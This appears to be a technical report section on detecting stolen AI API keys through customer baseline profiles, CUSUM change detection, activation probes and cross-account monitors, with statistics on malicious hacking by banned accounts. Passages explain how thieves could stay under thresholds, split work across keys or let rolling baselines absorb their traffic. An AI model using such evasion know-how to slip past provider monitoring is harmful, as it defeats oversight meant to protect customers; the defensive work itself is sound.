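Many businesses object to this because their prompts contain things that outsiders have no right to see. Anthropic heard from customers whose rules restrict who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. A baseline profile can also be sensitive, even if it records only the subject of each prompt, because a sudden run of questions about one competitor's finances could reveal a planned takeover.

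The objection may have lost providers some business. InfoQ (2026) repeats one Reddit user's unconfirmed account that a large Dutch bank does not allow Anthropic's models through Microsoft Foundry because of how the service handles data. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic retreated from its 30-day retention rule for enterprise customers after they complained. Eligible customers got zero data retention on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new safeguards were ready. AWS says this concession ends on Bedrock on 31 December 2026.

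Providers promise to limit who reads customers' data and what they use it for. Anthropic says that its staff can't read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Both Anthropic and OpenAI say that they don't train models on business customers' data without permission. These promises cover staff access and training, but they don't limit what an automatic profile may contain.

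The legal basis for monitoring customers' traffic is mostly the contract. OpenAI's data processing addendum (2024) allows the company to process customers' personal data to provide its services, which it says include "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring". It also requires OpenAI to follow the customer's written instructions. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, imposes a similar duty on companies that process personal data for someone else. It is debatable whether "monitoring" covers keeping a lasting profile of each person's behavior.

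The GDPR protects people rather than companies, so a profile of a nightly script that sorts invoices raises few problems under it. But a profile of one employee, or of the person behind a safety identifier, may well count as personal data. The privacy objection is also weaker for metadata than for content, because the provider needs much of the metadata to bill customers correctly.

Customers with more bargaining power can often negotiate an exemption from monitoring. For most of its own models, Google Cloud may log suspicious prompts from customers on its standard online terms, and its staff may read them. Customers with a Cloud Master Agreement, a separate contract that larger companies typically sign, are exempt by default. Large companies' keys probably have the highest spending limits, which would make them the most valuable to steal.

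## How is a customer's baseline profile built?

To build a baseline profile, a provider chooses whose traffic to describe and what to measure, then works out a normal range from past traffic. The provider scores new traffic against that range and must update the profile as the customer's business changes. Most of the arithmetic is simple enough to show with one invented example.

A chain of dental clinics uses a single API key to run an assistant that books appointments. On a weekday morning, the assistant sends about 400 requests an hour. About 0.5% of these are off-profile, meaning they are of a kind the assistant rarely sends. A thief then copies the key and uses it for hacking. Traffic rises only about 7.5%, to 430 requests an hour, but the off-profile share rises about twentyfold, to 10%.

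### Whose traffic to describe

A profile can cover an organisation, a project, a key or a single end user. Usage is usually easier to predict for narrower units. In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed billions of requests to Alibaba's AI service. Across all the clients of one model, the average input length in one part of the day could be 1.63 times the average in another. But the largest clients, taken individually, were stable over 48 hours in nearly everything except how many requests they sent. Much of the overall drift came from changes in these clients' shares of the total.

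If a company's chatbot and nightly script shared one profile, the company's average request would change every evening, although neither program had changed. A separate profile for each key avoids this, but the provider still needs a coarser profile of the whole organisation to catch thieves who create new keys.

Narrow units also have less history. In the Alibaba traffic, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. A provider with traffic like this has plenty of data on a few dozen customers and much less on the rest.

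### What to measure, and over what period

The provider turns the fields of each request into features, such as requests per hour, median input length, or the share of requests going to each model. The best features are ones that the customer rarely changes but a thief probably would. Request volume is a poor choice because it was the one thing that varied a lot for Alibaba's largest clients. Other features can be very steady. One client of an image model sent only images of the same size, about 1,200 tokens each, for the 24 hours that Xiang and colleagues measured. A hacking request made up entirely of text would look very odd in that client's traffic.

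Caching may offer another steady feature. When a request begins with the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse some of its earlier work, and it records how many tokens it reused. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) published a year of records from a platform that runs AI models, covering 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users. In the two months with caching data, most requests reused either nearly all of their input or almost none of it.

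The dental assistant begins every request with the same long instructions, so its reused share should be high and steady. A thief who left out those instructions would lower that share. The provider could measure this without storing any text, so it suits customers with zero data retention. However, Nixon and colleagues studied how to run models efficiently and did not test caching as a sign of theft. Most users on their platform also had little reuse, so the feature would help with only some customers.

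The baseline also depends on the period over which usage is counted. SecureAuth's *Anomalies* describes a product that monitors how a company's staff and software agents use AI. The product compares a user's daily spending with the previous 90 days, and the hourly number of tool calls with the same hour of day over the previous 60 days. An hourly count can reveal a change sooner than a daily one, but it also varies more by chance.

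### Scoring the number of requests

Suppose the dental assistant sent these numbers of requests between 10 and 11 o'clock on the last nine Tuesdays: 320, 345, 360, 385, 400, 415, 440, 460 and 2,000. The last figure came after the chain emailed every patient about free check-ups.

One unusual Tuesday distorts both the mean (569) and the standard deviation (538) of these numbers. An alarm set at 3.5 standard deviations above the mean would go off only at about 2,450 requests an hour.

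The median, or middle value, is 400, and it would still be 400 if the last figure were a million. To measure the spread in a similarly robust way, the provider takes the distance of each value from the median and finds the middle distance. This is the median absolute deviation, or MAD, and here it is 40. The robust z-score of a new value x is then:

z = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

Dividing the MAD by 0.6745 gives the scaled deviation, so that for bell-shaped data the score matches the number of standard deviations. The scaled deviation is about 60 for the dental assistant, so the hour that includes the thief's usage scores (430 − 400) / 60, or 0.5.

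Iglewicz and Hoaglin, in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, suggested labelling a value an outlier when its score is above 3.5 or below −3.5. SecureAuth's default thresholds are 3.5 for a person's tool calls, 4.5 for spending, and 5 for the tool calls of agents, which are busier. The dental assistant would have to reach 610 requests an hour to score 3.5.

The spread is better measured from the customer's history than calculated from theory, because real traffic is often burstier than a Poisson process, in which requests arrive independently at a steady average rate. Under a Poisson process, hourly counts around 400 would have a standard deviation of only 20, so the alarm would go off at 470, barely above the count on an ordinary busy Tuesday. Xiang and colleagues found that a Poisson process often described arrivals poorly, and that no single alternative fitted every model's traffic.

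A robust z-score is unreliable when usage barely varies. If a nightly script sends exactly 1,000 requests on most nights, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. If the MAD is tiny, a trivial change gets a huge score. Designers therefore set minimums, such as SecureAuth's rule of ignoring hours with fewer than 30 tool calls.

The nine values in the example all come from the same hour of the same weekday because traffic has daily and weekly cycles. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, traffic peaked on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC) and fell at night and at weekends. *Descriptive Statistics-Based Methods for Outlier Detection in Time Series* gives the example of a 75°F temperature, which may be unremarkable over a whole year but is a clear anomaly in January. Similarly, 400 requests at three in the morning would be alarming for a dental chain.

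An experiment in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, November 2026) shows how much the hour can matter. Canale simulated a large company's computer logs and hid attacks in them, including 39 cases of someone copying out data in bulk. Canale scored the logarithm of each volume, so a doubling counts equally for small and large users.

Baselines that compared each volume with the same hour on other days helped to find 29 of the 39 cases, while baselines that ignored the hour helped to find 24. The difference came from surges in copying between sites, where the hourly version found 7 of 14 cases and the other found 2. In the version that ignored the hour, nightly backups at about 30 times the daytime volume made large transfers look normal at any hour and caused all ten false alerts. Canale wrote the hourly baselines after seeing that the earlier ones missed such attacks,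 so the result shows that the repair worked but doesn't show whether it would catch something new.

### Scoring something never seen before

A z-score needs numbers, but many features are categories, such as the model or the network that a request comes from. For these, the provider can calculate surprise:

surprise = −log₂ p

Here p is the probability of the category based on the customer's past usage, and the unit is the bit. Each extra bit means the event was half as likely.

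A category that has never appeared has a past frequency of zero, which would make its surprise infinite. The usual fix is to add one imaginary request to each known category and one to a spare category for anything new. Suppose the dental assistant has sent 100,000 requests, all to the same model. The probability that its next request goes to a new model is then 1 in 100,002, which gives that request a surprise of 16.6 bits. For an invented research company that sends one request in a hundred to a model it has not used before, such a request has a surprise of only 6.6 bits.

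The score falls quickly if the provider keeps adding new requests to the history. After the thief has sent 1,000 requests to the new model, that model makes up about 1% of the assistant's history, and each further request has a surprise of under 7 bits. SecureAuth avoids this by treating a model as new if the user hasn't used it for at least 90 days, and by raising one alert per user that lists all the new models.

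Most users in Nixon and colleagues' data tried only a few models, but one heavy user spent most of a month on a handful and briefly used many others. Nixon and colleagues suggest that such users may be running routers, programs that choose a model for each request. A thief trying out a stolen key could briefly use many models in much the same way.

Adding up the surprises from different features is correct only when the features are independent. A customer who moves to a new hosting company may change network address and client software on the same afternoon, and a provider that simply adds the two surprises would count one event twice.

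### Turning requests into tasks

The 0.5% in the dental example comes from sorting requests by subject. An embedding model converts each request into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering method then groups the lists. K-means, a common method, starts with a fixed number of centres, assigns each request to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its requests, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The share of requests in each group is the customer's distribution over tasks.

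Clio, Anthropic's system for studying usage, groups its summaries this way. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tested it on 19,476 artificial chats whose subjects they already knew, and it recovered the categories with 94% accuracy. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, sorting the dental assistant's traffic would cost about 20 cents an hour. Their published findings about real usage exclude API customers, so they don't show how neatly business traffic falls into groups.

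For the dental assistant, the groups might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Task | Per 400 requests before the theft | Per 400 requests after the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Booking an appointment | 248 | 224 |
| Moving or cancelling one | 96 | 87 |
| Opening hours and prices | 36 | 33 |
| Insurance | 18 | 16 |
| Anything else (off-profile) | 2 | 40 |

If requests were independent, the number of off-profile requests in 400 would have a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.005 × 0.995), or about 1.4. Forty would be about 27 standard deviations above the expected two, so this measure easily detects the same thief who scored 0.5 on volume.

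The figure of 27 is too high because requests are not independent. One confused patient can send a dozen odd messages in a single conversation. A careful provider would check how much the hourly number of off-profile requests has varied instead of trusting the formula. Even if that number had occasionally reached ten, 40 would stand out. The score also doesn't show whether the strange requests are malicious, since they could be attacks on a hotel or a receptionist's homework.

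A provider can also compare old and new requests without sorting them into groups. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = (average similarity among new requests) + (average similarity among past requests) − 2 × (average similarity between new and past requests)

If the new requests resemble the old ones, all three averages are about the same and the result is close to zero. If some new requests are about something else, the old and new requests are less similar on average and the result is larger. Liu and colleagues set the alarm threshold by comparing batches of normal requests with each other, so they didn't need examples of attacks.

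The method was tested by mixing normal queries with queries from attackers trying to copy a model by collecting its answers, in batches of 1,500. The detector flagged 59% of batches when 5% of the queries came from an attacker, 93.7% when 10% did, and all of them when 25% did. It also flagged 0.3% of the normal batches.

This is encouraging for the dental case, where the foreign share is also about 10%. But the normal requests came from public collections such as film reviews and news articles, many of which are more uniform than a real company's traffic. Detection was also harder when the attacker's text resembled the normal text. At 430 requests an hour, the dental assistant would take about three and a half hours to fill one batch.

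### Unusual combinations

Some requests have features that are each normal but unusual in combination. Suppose the dental assistant gives short answers all day and writes one long schedule at two in the morning. A long answer at eleven in the morning would have a normal length and come at a normal hour, but that length and hour have never occurred together.

An isolation forest can find such cases. The program picks a feature at random, splits the data at a random value, and keeps splitting the pieces until each point sits alone. It does this for many random trees. An unusual point tends to end up alone after a few splits, because there is little else near it, while a point in a crowd takes many. The score is:

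score = 2^(−h/c)

Here h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the point, and c is the average for a typical point. A typical point therefore scores 0.5. With trees built from 256 points, c is about 10.2, so a point isolated after an average of four splits scores 0.76.

The method did poorly in Canale's simulation, finding 36% of the attacks with 270 false alarms a day. When Canale made some people in the company much more active than others, as they are in real life, the detection rate fell from 34% to 16%. A likely reason is that the program scored everyone against the same forest, so very active employees looked like outliers. A separate forest for each customer might do better, if the customer has enough history to build one.

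### Keeping the profile up to date

Customers change, so a profile has to change with them. One way is to use a rolling window, for example the last 30 days. Another is to blend in each day's figures:

new profile = (1 − a) × old profile + a × today

With a = 0.05, each day makes up 5% of the profile at first, and its weight halves about every two weeks.

With either method, an intruder's requests gradually become part of the baseline, whether or not the thief intends it. If the dental thief carried on for 21 days and nobody intervened, this formula would raise the profile's normal share of off-profile requests from 0.5% to about 6.8%. The provider would then expect 27 off-profile requests in every 400. The theft's score, based on the actual 40, would fall from 27 standard deviations to 2.6, below the usual threshold of 3.5. Three weeks is realistic, since the thieves in the METR and ShinyHunters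 cases both had about that long.

To prevent this, the provider can keep flagged traffic out of the profile until someone has checked it. It can also compare new traffic with both the current profile and an older copy. But a profile that never changed would soon be out of date. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, the median answer shrank within a year from a few hundred tokens to fewer than a hundred. Part of that drop came from a changing mix of users and models, so a single customer's usage may change less.

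Legitimate changes can be sudden too. If the dental chain adds a feature that answers its staff's questions about employment law, 10% of its requests may become off-profile overnight, as in the theft. The two cases can't be distinguished statistically, so the provider has to look at what the new requests contain or ask the customer. Once the customer confirms the launch, the provider can add employment law to the list of normal tasks. This is safer than raising the permitted share of off-profile requests, because hacking would remain off-profile.

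Canale tested a milder version of this problem by adding a product launch, a staff reorganisation and a holiday to the simulated company. False alarms from the baselines rose by about a quarter, from 317 to 393 a day.

### New customers

A new customer has no past to compare with. SecureAuth simply waits in some cases: its alert for activity at unusual hours can't go off until a user has at least 14 hours of prior history. A provider that doesn't want to leave new customers uncovered can borrow from similar ones:

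estimated rate = (n × own rate + k × similar customers' rate) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of requests the customer has sent so far, and k sets how much weight the provider gives the comparison. Suppose a hair salon chain's booking assistant has sent 200 requests, of which ten, or 5%, were off-profile. If other booking assistants have an off-profile rate of 0.5% and k is 1,000, the estimate is 1.25%, which is closer to the other assistants' rate than to the chain's own. If the chain continues at 5% for 20,000 requests, the estimate rises to 4.8% because it now depends mostly on the chain's own history.

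Canale's volume baselines use past values for each combination of user, table of data and hour of the day. If there are fewer than five values, the program falls back on that user's other hours, then on the user's other tables, and finally on other users of the same table. Canale did not build full peer groups, which would compare a person with colleagues in the same role, and lists this as an open gap.

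Borrowing a baseline from similar customers works only if the provider chooses those customers well. A firm that tests its clients' defences may look like an ordinary software company on its sign-up form, but its normal usage would look like theft when compared with that of such companies. Borrowing is most useful when a key is stolen in the customer's first week, because the customer's own history then includes the thief's usage from the start.

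### Customers who do almost everything

For some customers, even years of history don't yield a useful normal range. A general-purpose chatbot company might send 40,000 requests an hour through one key, 5% of them off-profile. The provider would then expect 2,000 off-profile requests an hour, with a standard deviation of 44. A thief who adds 40 more, about as many as in the dental case, moves the total by less than one standard deviation. If the chatbot's users already ask about computer security, the thief's requests may not even count as off-profile.

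Without safety identifiers, the profile of a very broad customer can reveal little except a large change in volume or cost. More data doesn't solve this, but safety identifiers might, by letting the provider build a small profile for each end user.

### Two published designs

Canale's study and Cloudflare's gateway are two detailed public examples of baselines for individual users, but neither is a model provider's own system. Canale's simulation contains no stolen AI keys, so its results are evidence only about the method in general.

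The simulated company, modelled on public descriptions of Google's infrastructure, has 200 employees and 23 software services, which together produce about 415,000 log entries a day. Canale hid 26 types of attack among these entries. The baselines covered 16 kinds of behaviour, such as a person using a new device, a program contacting a new destination, or a service reading far more data than usual. They were built from the first 12 hours of activity and updated continually afterwards.

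Over ten simulated runs, the baselines detected 56% of the attacks and raised 317 false alarms a day. If analysts had time for only ten false alarms a day and started with the highest scores, they would find 7% of the attacks. The baselines detected 57% of attacks involving people's accounts, but only 38% of those involving services, machines and other non-human identities. The lower rate is a little discouraging for API keys, which mostly belong to software.

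The signals became much more useful in combination. Canale fed them, together with signals from fixed rules, into a program that adds up evidence about each person or service over several hours. A signal with score s that normally goes off f times a day gets the weight:

weight = s / (1 + f/10)

A signal that almost never goes off keeps its full weight, while one that goes off 90 times a day keeps a tenth of it. With this change, analysts limited to the same ten false alarms a day would find 49% of the attacks instead of 7%.

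The baselines did much worse on real data. Canale ran them on 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include logins by a team the laboratory had authorised to attack it. The baselines found 37% of the 169 attack cases but raised 32,000 false alarms a day. Limited to 100 false alarms a day, they would have found none. The attackers' logins looked like the millions of legitimate logins in which someone used a machine for the first time. A model provider has richer records than a list of logins, especially if it can read the requests, but the gap between the simulated and real results is a good reason to distrust results from artificial traffic.

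Cloudflare's design is far simpler, and its customers can already use it. Cloudflare (2026) announced User Insights on 5 August. The feature groups requests into sessions and finds the 95th percentile of each user's session costs over the last 30 days, which is the amount that only 5% of that user's sessions exceed. According to Cloudflare, the system flags a session only if it costs more than twice that amount and also costs more than 99% of the organisation's sessions do, and it doesn't block anything. If requests carry no user identity, the system treats all of the traffic as one anonymous user.

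The second condition prevents alarms over small sums, but it also makes the rule miss small thefts. Lu and colleagues illustrate the need for personal baselines with an agent that always spends $5 a session and suddenly spends $50. In Cloudflare's traffic, a session has to cost about $200 to be among the most expensive 1%, so the rule would ignore the $50 session.

The rolling percentile can also quickly come to include an intruder's usage in the baseline. Suppose a user has ten sessions a day, or 300 in the 30-day window, and a thief adds two expensive ones a day. After eight days, the thief's 16 sessions make up just over 5% of the total. The 95th percentile then rises to the thief's level, so sessions of that cost no longer exceed twice the baseline. A median over the same 30 days would hardly change.

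Because the rule uses only cost, it would probably miss the dental thief too, unless the hacking requests cost much more than the bookings. Lu and colleagues say that Cloudflare is working on sorting prompts into categories such as coding and writing, so that an administrator can see when an account starts spending money in a category it has never used, as a dental booking assistant's account would if someone used it for coding.

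## How quickly can a change of user be noticed?

A provider that knows what is normal for a customer still has to decide how much odd traffic to see before it raises an alarm. If it acts on too little evidence, it will keep bothering honest customers. If it waits for too much, the thief will have finished. Statisticians worked out the best possible trade-off decades ago. Under ideal conditions, a detector could notice the thief using the dental chain's key after about ten minutes, but a thief who sent a twentieth as many requests could go unnoticed for 18 hours. (All the figures for the dental chain are invented, as before.)

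### Why one odd request is not enough

The dental assistant sends about 400 requests an hour, and 0.5% of them are off-profile even when nobody has stolen the key. An alarm on every off-profile request would therefore produce about two false alarms an hour. The provider could instead count the off-profile requests at the end of each hour, but a theft that began at 10:05 would then run for 55 minutes before the next check. The count would also reset to zero each hour, so slightly high counts over several hours would not accumulate.

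Factories also needed to notice quickly when a machine became faulty. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace the first solution to Shewhart, who in the 1920s proposed raising an alarm whenever a single measurement fell outside fixed limits. That rule is easy to run but can be very slow to find small changes, because it ignores earlier measurements. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running score, now called the cumulative sum or CUSUM.

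### Page's rule

Each request changes the score by its log-likelihood ratio. To find this, the provider divides the probability of that kind of request after a theft by its probability before one, and takes the natural logarithm. Suppose the provider expects a theft to raise the dental assistant's off-profile share from 0.5% to 10%. An off-profile request is then 20 times as likely after a theft as before, and ln(20) is about 3.0. An ordinary request is slightly less likely after a theft (90% against 99.5%), which gives about −0.1. The rule is:

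S_n = max(0, S_(n−1) + log-likelihood ratio of request n)

Here S_n is the score after the nth request. The provider raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, which is 13.8 in this example. Five requests might change the score like this:

| Request | Kind | Change | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Booking | −0.1 | 0, because the score can't go below zero |
| 2 | Off-profile | +3.0 | 3.0 |
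| 3 | Booking | −0.1 | 2.9 |
| 4 | Booking | −0.1 | 2.8 |
| 5 | Off-profile | +3.0 | 5.8 |

About 30 ordinary requests cancel out one off-profile request. In legitimate traffic, off-profile requests are 200 requests apart on average, so the score usually returns to zero before the next one arrives. After the theft, one request in ten is off-profile. In every ten requests, on average, the off-profile one adds 3.0 to the score and the nine ordinary ones subtract a total of 0.9, so the score rises by 2.1.

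Without the floor at zero, a month of honest bookings would push the score thousands of points below zero, and a thief could then send a huge number of requests before the score climbed back to zero.

A lower threshold detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) simulated a noisy signal whose average rose by a tenth of its standard deviation at observation 500, too little to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the change 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have been quicker but would have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

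### Lorden's bound

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, worked out how good this compromise can be. Suppose the provider wants an average of at least γ requests between false alarms. When γ is large, the shortest possible delay is about:

delay = ln(γ) / D

CUSUM achieves this with a threshold of ln(γ), which is 13.8 when γ is a million. The delay is for the worst case, in which the theft begins when the score is at zero. According to the review *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), Moustakides proved in 1986 that no other rule has a shorter worst-case delay for any γ. Halme and Koivunen found in a simulation that some rules are a little faster when the change comes long after monitoring began.

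D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the traffic after the theft and the traffic before it, which is the average amount of evidence that each request provides once the thief is active. It is zero if the theft leaves the mix of requests unchanged, and it grows as the two mixes become easier to tell apart. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the bound as the amount of evidence the detector needs, ln(γ), divided by the amount it gets from each observation, D.

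When each request is either off-profile or not, the formula is:

D = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Here p is the off-profile share before the theft and q is the share after it. The table gives the results for the dental assistant at 400 requests an hour, with γ set to one million.

| Off-profile share after the theft | D | Delay in requests | Delay in time | Thief's own requests before the alarm |
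|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.209 | 66 | 10 minutes | 6 |
| 1% | 0.0019 | 7,100 | 18 hours | 36 |
| 0.75% | 0.00054 | 25,400 | 63 hours | 64 |

The delay in detecting a small change grows with the inverse square of the change's size. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) gives this rule for a CUSUM used to detect when companies' AI models start giving worse answers. If a thief halves an already low rate of requests, detection therefore takes roughly four times as long, and the thief gets about twice as many requests through before then.

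Six requests may still be enough to do harm. The bound describes how soon a provider can know that the mix has changed and doesn't account for how dangerous each request is.

### The price at a million customers

At 400 requests an hour around the clock, a customer makes a million requests in about 104 days. If each customer triggers one false alarm in that time, a provider with a million such customers would get about 9,600 false alarms a day. If thefts are rare, nearly all the provider's alarms would be false.

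Halme and Koivunen note that a threshold of ln(γ) ensures an average gap of at least γ between false alarms, so the real gap may be longer. A provider can estimate the real gap by simulation and lower the threshold accordingly.

In theory, the provider can also eliminate most of these false alarms while increasing the detection delay by only about 50%. Raising γ from a million to a billion cuts them from 9,600 a day to about ten. The threshold depends on the logarithm of γ, so it rises only from 13.8 to 20.7. The delay increases from 66 requests to 99, or 15 minutes, for the 10% theft, and from 18 hours to 27 for the 1% theft.

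Real providers shouldn't expect such a good trade-off between fast detection and few false alarms, because the calculation only includes alarms that arise by chance in traffic that exactly fits the statistical model.

### When requests come in clusters

The formula treats requests as independent, but they come in conversations. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* for modelling them as a connected series, since each prompt may depend on earlier answers. For the dental assistant, five off-profile requests in a row would push the score past 13.8, so one confused patient who sent a dozen odd messages could set off the alarm without any theft. Even if ten bookings from other patients came between each odd message and the next, the alarm would go off at the seventh odd message.

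The standard remedy is to score each request by how likely it is given the ones before it. If half of all odd messages in honest conversations are followed by another odd one, a second odd message can add at most ln(2), or 0.7, to the score instead of 3.0. Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM that works this way, and say that under certain conditions it keeps the same kind of optimal delay. But it needs a good model of honest conversations. A cruder solution is to score each conversation once, however many messages it contains, and set the threshold by replaying the customer's past traffic.

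### When nobody knows what the thief will do

The provider has to guess the off-profile share after a theft before it can calculate log-likelihood ratios, and a bad guess can make the detector useless. The scores above assume a rise to 10%. With those scores, the running score tends to climb only if the real share exceeds about 3.2%. If a thief raised the share to 1%, the running score would keep falling back to zero.

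| Share the detector is set for | Delay if the real share is 10% | Delay if the real share is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66 requests | No upward trend, so probably no detection |
| 1% | About 210 requests, or half an hour | 7,100 requests |
| Both, as two scores in parallel | About 69 requests | About 7,500 requests |

Running two scores makes the delays in the last row only slightly longer, because the provider raises each threshold by ln(2) to keep the same guarantee on false alarms. If half an hour is fast enough to catch large thefts, a single detector set for the smallest theft worth catching is a reasonable alternative.

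Another method estimates the new share from recent traffic as it arrives. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested a monitor for a system that retrieves documents for a language model. The monitor wasn't given the error rate after a change, but it detected changes about as often as CUSUM and a similar detector that were. The exception was when the new rate was close to the permitted limit.

Detecting a change becomes much harder with many features. Halme and Koivunen give a bound under which each unknown quantity adds about half of ln(ln(γ)) to the evidence required. When γ is a million, that is 1.3 units per feature. A detector that watched 100 features, with no information about how a theft would change any of them, would need about 131 units on top of the original 13.8. Methods designed for changes in only a few features do better when only a few change. The extra evidence required is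 a good reason to choose a handful of features that a thief would probably disturb, instead of measuring everything.

### When the baseline moves

The false alarm rate is most sensitive to errors in the baseline. Suppose the provider measured the dental assistant's normal off-profile share as 0.5%, but it has since crept up to 1% because patients have started asking about parking. For the detector set for 10%, the guaranteed average gap between false alarms would fall from a million requests to about 10,000, or from 104 days to 26 hours. Raising γ to a billion would only bring the guaranteed gap back to about a million requests, a thousandth of what the provider expected, because the scores would still be based on the old baseline.

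A sudden, legitimate change in usage is worse. If the dental chain launched its employment-law feature and 10% of requests became off-profile, CUSUM would raise an alarm after about 66 requests, the same as for the thief. A faster detector would only raise this false alarm sooner.

Xie recommends that after a real change, operators stop relying on the old guarantee and measure the new normal before they trust the alarm again. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, reverses the usual problem for uncertain baselines by fixing the detection delay for a particular kind of change and then making false alarms as rare as possible. This may suit a provider that knows how long it is willing to leave a thief active but not exactly what each customer's normal traffic looks like.

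### Checking each request at once

A provider can also judge each request on its own while the model is still answering it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal signals at every token and scores how harmful the exchange looks. Set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless agent sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a second language model that read the text. In a test with 64 users at once, running the probe on an additional processor reduced the system's output by only 0.6%.

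Such a probe could stop the dental thief's first plainly harmful request, whereas CUSUM would let about six through. But because it is a misuse classifier, it would tend to flag a security firm's daily work and miss a thief who only wanted homework help. A false flag can also interrupt an honest customer mid-task, so a provider needs to be surer before blocking a request than before adding a point to a score.

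The two methods can work together. *SafeDream* (2026) takes a risk score for each turn of a conversation, subtracts the average for harmless conversations, and adds the remainder to a CUSUM. A provider could do the same for each key, subtracting that customer's own average. A security firm's usual high scores would then largely cancel out, while the same scores on the dental chain's key would add up, even if none was high enough to justify blocking a request. The provider would not have to guess the thief's off-profile share, but it would have to set the threshold from past traffic, because Lorden's calculation assumes true log-likelihood ratios and these scores are not.

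A score for each customer can still miss an attacker who divides the work among many keys, as the French-speaking hacktivist did. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts as they arrive and adds up their suspicion scores. Only the most suspicious groups go to a language model for review, so about 99% of requests had almost no extra delay. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 55% at the same refusal rate. The advantage was larger with ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, so it may be smaller in a real provider's traffic, where the ratio is probably far above 100 to one.

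### Reviewing the traffic later

Batch review means examining stored traffic together, for example every night. It can use slower methods, such as sorting all of a customer's requests into new groups, which Brown and colleagues consider too slow and expensive to repeat for every live request. The reviewer also sees what came both before and after each odd request, which makes it easier to work out when a theft began, and so which requests the customer shouldn't have to pay for.

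Some attacks can be recognized only in retrospect. Brown and colleagues cite a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which attackers targeted about thirty victims and split the work into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

Whether a nightly review is soon enough depends on how quickly the thief uses the key. METR lost nearly $29,000 a day for three weeks, so a nightly review that recognised the theft would have prevented most of the loss. In the Jet Night case, someone sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, and a nightly review could have come after all of them. At that rate, CUSUM would set off the dental assistant's alarm in under a third of a second, after five off-profile requests in a row.

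A provider can use the fast method to decide where to apply the slow one. *A new look at warning and action lines of surveillance schemes* (1992) proposed a similar approach for industrial processes, in which the operator responds to a CUSUM alarm by collecting data as fast as possible until the alarm is lifted or the process stops. A model provider already has the data, so it could instead set a low first threshold that triggers a closer automatic reading of the key's next requests, and contact the customer only if that reading also looks suspicious.

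Batch review of content needs stored text, which the provider may not have for customers with zero data retention. CUSUM needs only the latest score, a single number for each key. The provider can classify each request as it arrives, update the score and discard the text, and the score will still include evidence from earlier requests.

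## What do reconnaissance, exploit writing and self-replication look like in the traffic?

Counting the requests that don't fit a customer's normal pattern can reveal that someone new is using the key, but the provider has to read those requests to tell whether that person is attacking anyone. The requests usually contain plenty of evidence of an attack, because many attackers now work through agents. An agent's program sends the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model answers with a command. The program runs the command and includes the output in its next request. The provider therefore sees both the attacker's commands and much of what the victim's computers send back.

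Honest customers produce similar traffic. Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission, teachers set exercises on old vulnerabilities, and ordinary programmers spend much of their day fixing code that crashes.

### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done, picked out the attack techniques, and matched them to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. ATT&CK groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim, such as reconnaissance or stealing data. This gave 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

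| Use of the model | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising malicious files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or avoiding security software | About 55% |
| Hiding code inside a legitimate running program | 30.3% |
| Lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to others in the same network) | 6.5% |

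Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. Lateral movement appeared in only 54 accounts and made up 0.7% of the observations, or roughly a hundred. A provider that trained a detector on these accounts would have plenty of examples of malware writing but very few of lateral movement.

The rare accounts that used lateral movement also had higher risk scores, averaging 56.4 out of 100 against 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues based the score on the person's intent and skill (up to 35 points), how much the model could help (up to 35), and actual or potential harm (up to 30). Part of the gap may be built into the score, since someone already inside a network can do more harm.

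The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Requests for help finding user accounts inside a compromised system became more common, while requests for help with phishing became less common. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the rise in risk.

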